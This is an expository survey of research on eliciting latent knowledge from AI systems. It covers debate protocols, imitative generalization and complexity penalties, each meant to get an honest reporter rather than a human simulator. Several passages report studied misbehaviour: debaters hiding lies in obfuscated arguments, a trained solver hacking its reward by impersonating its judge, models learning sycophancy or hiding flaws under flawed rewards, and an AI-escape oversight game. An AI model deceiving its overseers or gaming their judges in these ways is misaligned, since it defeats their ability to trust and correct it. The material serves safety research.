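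Step 6 has a further gap because the reporter now has to simulate people at the end of a long process in which each AI helps them train the next. The Alignment Research Center concedes in its account of the contest that such a simulator may be too slow or too complex for training to select it, or may even answer every question correctly. A builder relying on this would need a new argument that the simulator is complex and that its complexity matters on the training data. Another response is to have an optimizer search directly for the best improvement to the human net, which is the idea behind imitative generalization.

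### Extrapolating to judges nobody can afford

If the budget runs out before the science has gone far enough, developers might train on the stages they can complete and extrapolate, as in the proposals that use a series of increasingly careful judges. Here *H*(*n*) is a human judge after *n* rounds of AI-assisted inquiry. The reporter may again learn to simulate a later judge, *H*(*M*), who still misses some tampering. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a world where simulating *H*(*M*) is both simpler and faster than translating, so nothing in training favours the direct translator.

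Developers cannot find out what a later round would have concluded just by tagging each label with its round. If they ran 20 rounds and then ask for the verdict of round 1,000, the most likely explanation of a label marked "1,000" may be a typing error. Christiano and colleagues describe a more sinister version of this problem for operator labels. If the operator seems to be exploiting physics that no human knows, the best explanation may be that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI has taken over.

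Harris and colleagues came close to testing a numerical tag in their experiment on one-digit sums. The tag showed how strongly the evaluator rewarded agreement with the user. They varied it from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and set it to 0 at deployment. The model approved fewer wrong sums as the tag was lowered, including at values not used in training.

In their other experiment, which used verbal tags, they trained a Llama model on political writing labelled with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it to write for an "unbiased" evaluator. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model, before any biased training, scored 82.0% with the same instruction. The labels therefore undid a little under half of the damage, and the model could draw on its existing understanding of "unbiased".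 It would have no similar understanding of what people would believe after a thousand rounds of a science that stopped at twenty, because no text describes those beliefs.

### What debate can guarantee

Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate works. Researchers have since tried to establish when it does, and the main obstacle is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into parts so that everyone knows one part is wrong but nobody can find it. For example, a quick test can prove that a large number isn't prime, even when it is the product of two secret primes. A debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into intervals, and assert that none of the intervals contains a factor. To identify the false assertion, the opponent would have to factor the number, and there is no known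 efficient way to do that.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the opponent's job easier. A *prover* splits the claim into *q* subclaims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, only has to estimate each one's probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge. If one subclaim is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/*q* and the prover gets very little reward.

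An estimator could also use low probabilities to defeat a correct but delicate argument, so honest provers need arguments that tolerate small errors. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, *z′* a version with random errors, and *D* the rule that combines the answers into a verdict. The argument is *ρ*-stable at that step if, for every *ε* > 0,

$$\Pr[z'_i\neq z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[D(z')\neq D(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon .$$

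Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, which gives *ρ* = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study overturns the majority and *ρ* = 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer every question that arises in it. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable, with computation comparable to its opponent's. (An earlier version defined stability wrongly, which broke the main theorem. The July 2026 revision repairs it.)

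Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) strengthen the result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, the opponent either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random with suitably chosen probabilities. The opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ* in each round, and so follows the error through *d* rounds with probability at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>. Repeating the debate on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* times, where *n* is the length of the question, makes exposing the lie very likely. The guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can find the flaw with substantially fewer than *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> queries.

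These theorems define the correct answer by an argument whose basic steps human judgment would accept, so they can help people reach conclusions they could in principle have checked with enough time. If a prover has no stable argument that the diamond is safe, the protocol rejects the claim as a precaution. But in the transistor attack, people might wrongly accept a basic step such as "the camera's memory is working normally", which could let a false claim pass. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, which saves human time, but it does not establish the resources needed to train debaters who can explain what the predictor knows.

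### Whether weak judges reach the truth

Experiments on debate use questions whose answers the researchers know and whose concepts the judges can understand. They test whether assistants can bring people to the truth, which ARC grants, but not the claim that doing so would require too many resources.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports 507 human judgments from five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI arguing for one of the answers produced no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50%, so the judges were only moderately better than chance even after the debate.

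Rhetoric can also lead people to the wrong answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AIs debate who committed the crime in short detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, fallacies or an anchoring first impression. Across 369 participants, the rewrites shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to arguments already selected for their persuasive effect. Training debaters to win would also select for arguments with this effect.

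With AI judges, the results vary by model. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, and adding a critic helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition may not hold in ELK, where the judge may have no way to check the critic's claims.

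The assistant strategy also needs a chain of such steps, with each generation helping to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They rated language models in four games between an overseer and an opponent, fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability, and calculated the best number of steps for crossing a given ability gap. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the weaker player about one win in eleven, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates also rest on models from early 2025 that were only prompted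 to deceive.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini model solved competition-style maths problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the answers, and its verdicts supplied the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to trick the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or another participant. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy fell much less afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.

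In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic correct labels during training. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or its feedback was too noisy. Either way, what the critic learned was hard to pass on to the judge, even in mathematics, where the two share concepts.

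## Imitative generalization

Imitative generalization is meant to give people the benefit of what gradient descent can learn from data, without making them discover it through science. It searches for background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. People then apply that knowledge to new cases. Christiano (2020) introduced the idea in *Learning the prior*. *Imitative Generalisation* (Barnes, 2021), based on joint work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains a simpler version and describes it as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

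Suppose developers train a network on forecasts from past years and then ask it about future years. Many rules may fit the past equally well, and which one the network learns depends on its architecture and training. Christiano describes this as an implicit *prior*, a set of expectations that the network brings to the data. This prior is very different from a sensible person's, so the network may draw conclusions that no sensible person would. If there were only a few pages of data, people could read them and make the forecasts themselves. Imitative generalization is meant for datasets with billions of examples, which nobody can read.

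### The algorithm

Let *D* be a set of questions *x* with known answers *y*, and *D\** a set of questions whose answers the developers want. Let *z* be a piece of background knowledge, which for now can be a text. People supply two kinds of judgment. Prior(*z*) is how probable a person finds *z* before seeing the data. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person gives to answer *y* to question *x* if they take *z* to be true. The method looks for

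$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log \text{Prior}(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

The first term rewards a *z* that people find plausible, and the sum rewards a *z* that helps them predict the known answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, derives this formula from Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent given *z*, *z\** is the background knowledge that a person would find most probable after studying all of *D*.

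Nobody could judge every candidate *z* against every example, so models learn to imitate the judgments. In Barnes's version the procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for *z* are, and a model learns to predict these judgments. It is easier for people to say which of two candidates is more plausible than to give a probability, so in practice they would compare pairs.
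2. People see a question from *D*, a possible answer and a candidate *z*, and judge how plausible the answer is if *z* is true. A second model learns to predict these judgments.
3. An optimizer uses both models to search for the *z* with the highest score. As the search reaches new kinds of *z*, people judge some of them and the developers retrain the models.
4. People receive *z\** and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in *D\**. A third model learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

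Each model only has to handle cases like those it was trained on. People using *z\** generalize from *D* to *D\**, and the final model imitates them, which gives the method its name.

This protects against systematic errors but not against very rare ones. A commenter on *Learning the prior* imagined a model that trains on *N* answers and then gives 10*N* more, where each answer has a 1 in 10*N* chance of being catastrophic. Such a model has about a 90% chance of showing no catastrophe in training and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method only bounds average quality and that developers would need something else for rare failures. But without the method, they could not even tell which answers to the new questions were good.

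### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with a dataset of dog photographs. The people labelling them know what dogs look like but not the breed names. Every husky in *D* is on snow, while some in *D\** are on grass. A network can fit *D* by learning that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, and it will then misclassify the huskies on grass.

Some invented numbers show how the human prior changes the result. Suppose *D* has 100 photos, half of them huskies on snow and half greyhounds on grass, and the search has found two candidates for *z*. One says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other says that a husky is any dog photographed on snow. Snow is easier to recognise than a breed, so a person following the snow rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a person following the description of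 the dog. But people find the snow rule absurd and give it a prior probability of one in a million, against one in ten for the description. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Candidate *z* | log Prior(*z*) | Fit to 100 photos | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −2.3 | −5.1 | −7.4 |
| Any dog on snow | −13.8 | −1.0 | −14.8 |

Selecting only for fit would produce the snow rule, whereas imitative generalization selects the description. A person using that description will probably label a photo of a husky on grass correctly.

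With enough photos, however, the snow rule's better fit outweighs the prior. Each photo adds about 0.04 to the rule's advantage in fit, while its disadvantage in plausibility stays at 11.5, so it has the higher score from 280 photos onwards. A better *z* could avoid this, for instance one that describes the dog and adds that the huskies in this collection happen to be on snow. People would then do as well on *D* as with the snow rule, and would know not to rely on snow elsewhere. But the search has to find such a *z*, and people have to be able to use it.

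### What it would add to ELK

In the SmartVault, *x* is the action sequence and the first part of the video, *y* is the second part, and *z* is a change to the human Bayes net. The camera supplies the correct *y*, so the search doesn't require anyone to judge what really happened. After the search, people adopt the new net and use it to operate the vault and label the results, with AI assistants helping them handle its size.

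AI-assisted science could run out of compute because people had to understand every discovery. In imitative generalization they can take *z* on trust, so the search can adopt an obscure fact about transistors because it improves predictions of the footage. ARC hopes that people would end up with the best net that anyone could find within the compute budget, rather than the best that science could find. People's labels would then penalise a reporter whose inferences are only as good as science allows.

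The method could also make debate more useful. Some questions depend on patterns spread across a huge dataset, and honest debaters might have to go through much of the data each time to settle one. With *z*, they could cite what the search had already found in the data.

### A model without diamonds

The builder hopes the search will add detail to the human net without changing its familiar parts, so that people learn how transistors behave while "diamond" and "robber" keep their meanings. But the best net for predicting video may have no node for either. In ARC's counterexample, people adopt such a net and can forecast the footage accurately, but cannot use it to tell whether the diamond is still in the room.

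People would probably find a *z* that never mentions ordinary objects implausible, so the human prior offers some protection. As in the husky example, this protection is a fixed penalty weighed against a predictive advantage that grows with the data. The search might also keep the old nodes but change what they mean, which ARC considers just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. If the "diamond" node came to stand for the picture of a diamond on the screen, people reading it would conclude that a photograph over the lens was a real diamond.

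How likely such a mismatch is depends on how future models work internally. The easiest case to imagine is an AI that models the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. ARC doesn't expect this case to arise, and suspects that ordinary science would handle it unusually well by tracking how atoms make up the objects. An AI might instead predict society using alien principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, where the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not resemble what people would call concepts at all. It cites large language models, in which researchers can recognise only some of the internal computation. ARC also finds it plausible that such models mostly use human concepts, but it doesn't have to settle the question because it looks for solutions that work even in the worst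 case.

The builder replies that although people could not have discovered this net by science within the budget, they now have it in front of them and can watch it work. ARC compares this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that turns it into video. Working out the rules of that simulation from the inside might take tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to tables and diamonds, and the right correspondence might "click into place" once they found it. If people can reliably recognise the right correspondence, developers might be able to turn that ability into a loss function and train a reporter with it.

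Recognising a correspondence seems easier than discovering the net, but a builder still has to say how people would recognise the correct correspondence for any net the breaker might choose. The procedure can take more time than people have, as long as it would work if they had the time. ARC has no such procedure. If people instead label only the scenes they are sure about, both reporters will fit the labels again. This is the original ELK problem, except that the simulator now uses the best net people can understand.

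ARC calls this remaining problem *ontology identification*, which means finding how a model's picture of the world corresponds to the human one when the model only does inference in an unfamiliar net. Christiano arrived at this problem through imitative generalization. The original worry was that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with its own goals, and the method seemed to offer a way to learn what such an agent knows without creating it. But people can't use that knowledge to tell whether a plan is dangerous unless they can connect it to things they care about. ARC also hopes to apply the method to models that themselves learn or plan, and is unsure whether ontology identification is 50% or 5% of what remains of ELK.

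### Finding a usable *z*

So far this section has assumed that the search would work. To be competitive, the search has to be nearly as easy as training a network on *D* directly, and Christiano sees several reasons it may be harder. Finding a good *z* may be harder than fitting a network. Predicting a person's answer given any of many possible *z*'s may be harder than predicting the answer itself, and the two tasks have to be done together.

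Text is particularly hard to search over because it has no gradient to show which small change would improve it. One remedy is to have people suggest hypotheses or small changes to the current *z*, then train a model to imitate their suggestions. The model would represent possible *z*'s as points in a compact numerical space, which an optimizer could search more easily.

A text containing everything a vision model knows about images would also be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that text could efficiently convey knowledge of something like protein folding. Christiano at first imagined a *z* at least as large as a library, which another model would produce piece by piece. Debaters would cite the relevant passages, so nobody would have to read all of it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a comment from about a year later, when Christiano had moved away from this view and thought *z* would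 have to reflect the structure of the neural network itself. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on prover-estimator debate, came to a similar view.

Barnes had already suggested a *z* of this kind, made up of a neural network and notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". People could then leave some of the work to the network. Barnes compares this to a blind person labelling dog photos. Written instructions would have to explain how to find edges by doing arithmetic on pixels. If the person instead had a network with notes identifying the detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could read off the results.

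The notes have to be true, and good predictions don't guarantee that. If a note called the snow detector a husky detector, people would still label every photo in *D* correctly. The human prior has to rule out such a note. A person who saw that the supposed husky detector responded to snow, and not to ears or coat, could reject the note as implausible. True notes are much harder to tell from false ones when the concepts are less familiar, and it is unclear what notes would let people use all of a network's latent knowledge.

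Barnes compares the approach to *microscope AI*, in which developers train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge instead of the network. Imitative generalization searches directly for knowledge people can understand, rather than extracting it afterwards. Both approaches work only if the knowledge can be expressed in a form people can understand.

### Judging a *z* that nobody can read

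A person may need only a few passages of *z* to answer one question, but Prior(*z*) depends on all of it. Suppose *z* consists of 1,000 statements, and a person is 99% sure of each. If the statements are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. In a real *z* the statements would depend on one another in complicated ways, and people can only think about a few at a time.

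One hope is to have people judge small groups of statements and compute the probability of the full set from those judgments. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show why this can fail. Take the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Each has probability ½, and any two are both true with probability ¼. These probabilities stay the same if "the roll is 2 or 3" replaces the third statement. But all three original statements are true together with probability ¼, while the three statements in the changed set can never all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore give accurate probabilities for every pair and still mislead the judge about the full set.

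There is also no obvious way to sort the statements into separate groups. In an example of Irving's, a model generates statements from points in a smooth numerical space, moving in tiny steps from "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each statement is closely related to its neighbours and the first is unrelated to the last, but no boundary separates the related from the unrelated. Irving and colleagues think the next step is to understand when estimates from small groups go wrong, so that developers know how large a safety margin to leave.

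Errors in human judgment matter more because an optimizer is searching for a high score. Retraining in step 3 corrects a model that mispredicts what people find plausible, but it doesn't help if people themselves overrate some kinds of falsehood. An accurate model of their judgments will overrate those falsehoods too, and the search will tend to find them. Christiano suggests treating people as a source of reasonable priors while studying the search, and dealing with their irrationality separately. For ELK this puts off a serious difficulty, because a builder needs to rule out a *z* that is plausible but false.

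### Playing the training game

ARC also considers combining imitative generalization with regularizers, such as a penalty on computation, that are meant to favor the direct translator over the human simulator. These regularizers do not reliably produce an honest reporter, but some might force a dishonest one to use direct translation for some questions and shortcuts for others in order to answer quickly enough. ARC thinks it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better regularizers could make bad reporters typically behave this way.

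Such a reporter would still give bad answers whenever a shortcut failed. But if developers knew the shortcuts in advance, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those shortcuts. The human simulator should score worse in this search, because direct translation is by assumption part of the best strategy. The developers could then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator.

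In general nobody will know the shortcuts, since they depend on the predictor, the data and the regularizer. ARC proposes using imitative generalization to find them. A person with AI assistants plays the training game, trying by any means to score as well as possible on the labels and the regularizer. The developers search for the *z* that helps this person most, which should contain both the translator and the shortcuts. They then give the same person the same *z* and ask for true answers instead of high-scoring ones.

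This would improve on the earlier version, in which *z* only had to predict video and might contain no information about diamonds. Here a good score requires answers to questions about diamonds, and the regularizer is supposed to make translation the efficient way to get them. The proposal works only if people can find strategies as good as those gradient descent would find. ARC thinks the human prior might even give people an advantage, but they need the strategies in a form they can use, which may take more resources than building the same strategies into a network. They must also be able to distinguish the translator from the shortcuts. In its advice for a developer who had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, ARC calls combining imitative generalization with several regularizers particularly promising, if anyone can get imitative generalization to work.

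### Related experiments

Nobody seems to have tested imitative generalization in full. The nearest experiment is in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, where Biddulph and colleagues (2026) stored what a language model learned in readable instructions instead of in its weights. In June 2026 a commenter on the paper's announcement noted the similarity to imitative generalization and knew of no empirical work on that method.

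The researchers built three tasks with flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. In the second, the model got more reward for agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had previously trusted AI advice. In the third, the model had to build chains of words and criticise its own work, and it could get more reward by hiding the flaws. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions to increase the reward.

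The resulting instructions usually described how to cheat when they led to frequent cheating. Models that learned to cheat at similar rates through ordinary reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The researchers then had a language model delete the parts about cheating from the instructions, which reduced cheating and generally preserved the legitimate improvements. ARC similarly hopes to remove the shortcuts and keep the translator.

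The comparison with imitative generalization is loose because no human prior guided the search, and a language model followed the instructions instead of a person. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) comes closer on the prior, since it fits a prior over natural-language hypotheses to human judgments. But people didn't state or assess any hypotheses, so it doesn't test whether they could judge a given *z*.

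Biddulph and colleagues also met two of the difficulties that the theory predicts. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. In a few cases, the instructions still caused some cheating after the language model had removed the main description of it, because phrases that looked harmless had the same effect indirectly. They think a careful human reader could probably catch such phrases. That is reasonable for a single prompt, but much less so for a *z* that holds everything a large network has learned.

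## Penalizing complexity and computation time

A builder can also leave the labels as they are and change which reporter training prefers among those that fit them. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not rule this out, because two reporters that give the same answers may compute them differently, and a regularizer can penalise the computation itself. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\text{error on the labelled questions}+\lambda R(\theta),$$

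where *θ* is the reporter's parameters, *R* is the penalty and *λ* sets its weight. To penalise complexity, Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the squared parameters as *R*. To penalise computation, they use the time the reporter takes to answer, which only works if the parameters control how long it runs. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have zero error and the smaller penalty decides between them.

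Both penalties seem at first to favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain the whole human Bayes net, including every concept and how it relates to the others, while the translator only needs a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. The simulator also has to do inference in that whole net to answer even one question about the diamond, while the translator can look up the answer.

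### Why the translator can be more complex

The complexity of the human simulator depends only on the human net, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes, whereas the translator's complexity has no fixed limit. For example, if a reporter must report how many people are in a room, the translation is fairly short when the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, and gets progressively longer for molecules, atoms and fields. At some point, defining a person in the predictor's terms takes more parameters than describing how people reason.

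Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is unrealistic and that physics would run out of layers. But the inner workings of existing neural networks look complex enough that translating them might take many parameters. Training a separate reporter for a single question doesn't avoid the problem, because even one concept can have an arbitrarily long definition. Other ways of favouring simple models, such as stopping training early, fail for the same reason.

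### The Game of Life

ARC makes the argument precise using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor knows these rules and tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain the counts with objects. One type of object, "D", has size 5 and moves diagonally, and people believe that "active" regions emit a D on 2% of steps. They predict that a D at (4, 10) on step 30 will be at (5, 11) on step 34.

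An earlier version of the example, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021), shows how a human simulator could give a wrong answer. People send a glider, a small moving pattern, through a region to check whether anything is there, and protect its path with thick walls of unchanging cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into a churning "soup" that keeps its cell counts constant. The wall looks intact, so people trust the result, even though the soup can let something through to deflect the glider. The direct translator would report soup, while the human simulator would report a wall.

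In the notation of the first section, *s′* is a history of cells, *s* a history of objects, and *ω* the observed counts. Asked for the probability that object *X* is at some place and time, the two reporters compute

$$\text{Translator}=\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid\omega)\,\big[s'\text{ contains the cell pattern of }X\big],$$

$$\text{Simulator}=\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid\omega)\sum_{s}P\big(s\mid O(s)=O'(s')\big)\,\big[s\text{ contains }X\big],$$

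where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The translator needs a list of cell patterns, one for each kind of object. The simulator needs people's rules about how objects behave. ARC argues that as the patterns grow, the list grows in proportion to the number of cells in them, while the rules grow more slowly. The same goes for running time. The translator has to check every cell in a pattern, whereas people would look at a larger world through correspondingly coarser counts.

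ARC gives no figures, but invented ones can show at what object size the advantage shifts between the translator and human inference. Suppose there are five kinds of object with a definite pattern, each filling a square *w* cells wide. At one bit per cell, the translator's list takes 5*w*² bits. Suppose people's rules take 10,000 bits, plus 10 log₂ *w* bits for the objects' sizes and speeds. For the running time, suppose the camera always supplies a million counts and human inference takes 1,000 operations per count, while the translator checks *w*² cells.

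| Width of pattern (cells) | Translator, bits | Simulator, bits | Translator, operations | Simulator, operations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 500 | 10,033 | 100 | 10⁹ |
| 100 | 50,000 | 10,066 | 10⁴ | 10⁹ |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 10,100 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 10 million | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10,233 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |

With these numbers, the simulator becomes the simpler reporter once patterns are 45 cells wide, and the faster one once they are about 31,600 cells wide. The last row isn't far-fetched by the standards of the earlier write-up, where each count covers a square 10 million cells wide.

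ARC's counterexample only requires a possible world in which some patterns have no short description. It therefore holds even if a builder correctly objects that large objects are often regular. The translator can store a repeating pattern as a small tile and a rule for repeating it, but not every pattern repeats. The figures for time depend on a more doubtful assumption, that people's inference from the counts continues to take little computation.

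The rules of the Game of Life fit in one sentence, so the predictor here can be far simpler to describe than the translator. A builder therefore can't assume that the predictor already needs many parameters and that the translator will add comparatively few.

### Reusing the predictor's model of people

A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them needs a model of human reasoning. A reporter trained on the same network could reuse that model instead of supplying its own, as it has had to so far. It would then only need to specify which part of the predictor's model to read, which further reduces the penalty on the human simulator.

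Christiano had this case in mind when he first wrote about the problem. ARC's report instead focuses on a reporter that builds its own model of people. First, methods that stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model would not stop it from building another, which may still be simpler than translation. Second, this counterexample also covers predictors that have learned nothing about people.

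Sharing might help the honest reporter too. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers this in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano. A predictor's model of people contains a lot of information about language, and the translator might reuse that information to connect words with the things they refer to. Hubinger finds it quite plausible that this would remove the simulator's advantage. The advantage would remain if the predictor models people as collections of neurons, because the translator could not easily read the meaning of words from them. If the predictor instead represents human reasoning at a higher level, it also represents human mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse that model may copy them.

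### Making the honest answer pay for itself

In mid-2021 Christiano proposed a training scheme that would make this reuse favour the direct translator. It uses a *simplicity prior*, under which a model that takes *n* bits to describe has a prior probability of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. He imagined a world model that takes *N* bits, with *N* around a trillion, and two output heads that could be added to it. The honest head, which is the direct translator, takes 10,000 bits because it has to specify how language relates to the world model. The other head predicts human answers and takes only 1,000 bits, since the world model already contains the humans. Ordinary training therefore favours the dishonest model, which takes *N* + 1,000 bits in total, over the honest one, which takes *N* + 10,000.

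Christiano's idea is that the honest model in effect pays for language twice, once in its head and once in its description of people who speak it. If training fixed the honest head first, the head could help to specify the people. The scheme has two stages:

1. Choose both heads at random from the prior, together with half of the world model. Leave out everything about how people answer questions.
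2. Fill in the rest of the world model at random, and keep trying until the two heads agree on the training questions.

The first stage costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would cost another *N*/2, but most ways of filling in the world model produce people who misuse language, and the heads then disagree. If a randomly chosen model of people uses language correctly with probability 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, the requirement that the heads agree supplies 10,000 bits of the description for free:

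$$\Big(\frac N2+11{,}000\Big)+\Big(\frac N2-10{,}000\Big)=N+1{,}000 .$$

*Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) explains the saving as a case of rejection sampling, which means drawing at random and discarding whatever fails a test. Let *a* be the outcome of the first stage, *b* that of the second, and *G* the condition that the heads agree. The procedure changes the prior probability *p*(*a*, *b*) of a combination that passes the test to

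$$p_G(a,b)=\frac{p(a,b)}{p(G\mid a)} .$$

A first-stage choice gains the most when the condition rarely holds for it. A commenter compares this to opening doors. Seeing a locked door open shows that the key was the right one, while seeing a door open with a push reveals nothing about the key. The honest head is like the locked door because it agrees with the people in the world model only if they use language correctly. Two copies of the human-predicting head agree whatever those people are like, so choosing them saves nothing.

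Nobody could train a large network by trying world models at random until one passed. Christiano hoped that gradient descent could approximate this by alternating between the two stages, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to detect them. At best, the scheme ends in a tie. Christiano didn't think it could save more than the penalty for the honest head, since the network could always make the two heads agree by copying one to the other.

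### Breaking the tie

Christiano added a second way of labelling to give the honest head an advantage. In the "simple" process, a person on the scene answers the questions. In the "complex" process, people gather camera footage, other people's answers and computer records, and use AI assistants to work out what happened. The developers assemble a small dataset in which the simple labels are right, and a larger one that also includes some cases where the simple process errs and the complex process catches the mistake. The two heads have to agree on the small dataset, and the first head has to fit the larger one.

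Christiano supposed that a head that predicts the simple process takes 1,000 bits and one that predicts the complex process takes 2,000. The simple head can't come first, because it would reproduce the mistakes that the large dataset corrects. That leaves six combinations:

| First head | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
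| Honest | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | *N* + 10,000 |
| Complex | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Complex | Simple | at least 2,000 | under 1,000, if all goes well | over *N* + 1,000 |

The combination that needs the fewest bits has the honest head first. But its advantage comes entirely from the extra 1,000 bits that Christiano assigned to predicting the complex process. He thought this figure plausible because a model can't easily simulate AI assistants as large as itself. He mainly worried that predicting the simple process efficiently might need equally elaborate tricks. The assumption in the last row also has to hold. If the complex and simple heads agree too rarely in random world models, their agreement saves more than 1,000 bits and the dishonest combination needs the fewest bits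 instead. Christiano called the assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and expected few of the details to survive.

### Cheaper conditions

Hubinger's analysis mostly concerns the scheme's first step, the attempt to reach a tie. He replaces the second head with a yes-or-no output that checks whether a condition holds. This shows that agreement between the heads is only one of many conditions a model could impose. A dishonest model can reduce its penalty by choosing a different condition that is simple to state and rarely true.

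For instance, the dishonest model could require that its world model be logically consistent. The honest model can require both consistency and agreement, but the two savings may overlap. To use invented numbers, suppose consistency alone saves *c* bits and already settles 4,000 of the 10,000 bits that agreement would have supplied, so adding agreement saves only 6,000 more. The dishonest model then costs *N* + 1,000 − *c* bits. The honest model costs *N* + 11,000 − *c* − 6,000 = *N* + 5,000 − *c* bits, which is 4,000 more, so the complexity penalty favors the dishonest model.

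A stronger attack uses the training data. If one part of each input can be predicted from another, a dishonest model can require its world model to make this prediction correctly. Few world models can do so, so this requirement alone specifies most of the world model, probably including how people talk. Also requiring agreement then adds almost no further information. Hubinger considers this probably the most damaging objection to the original scheme.

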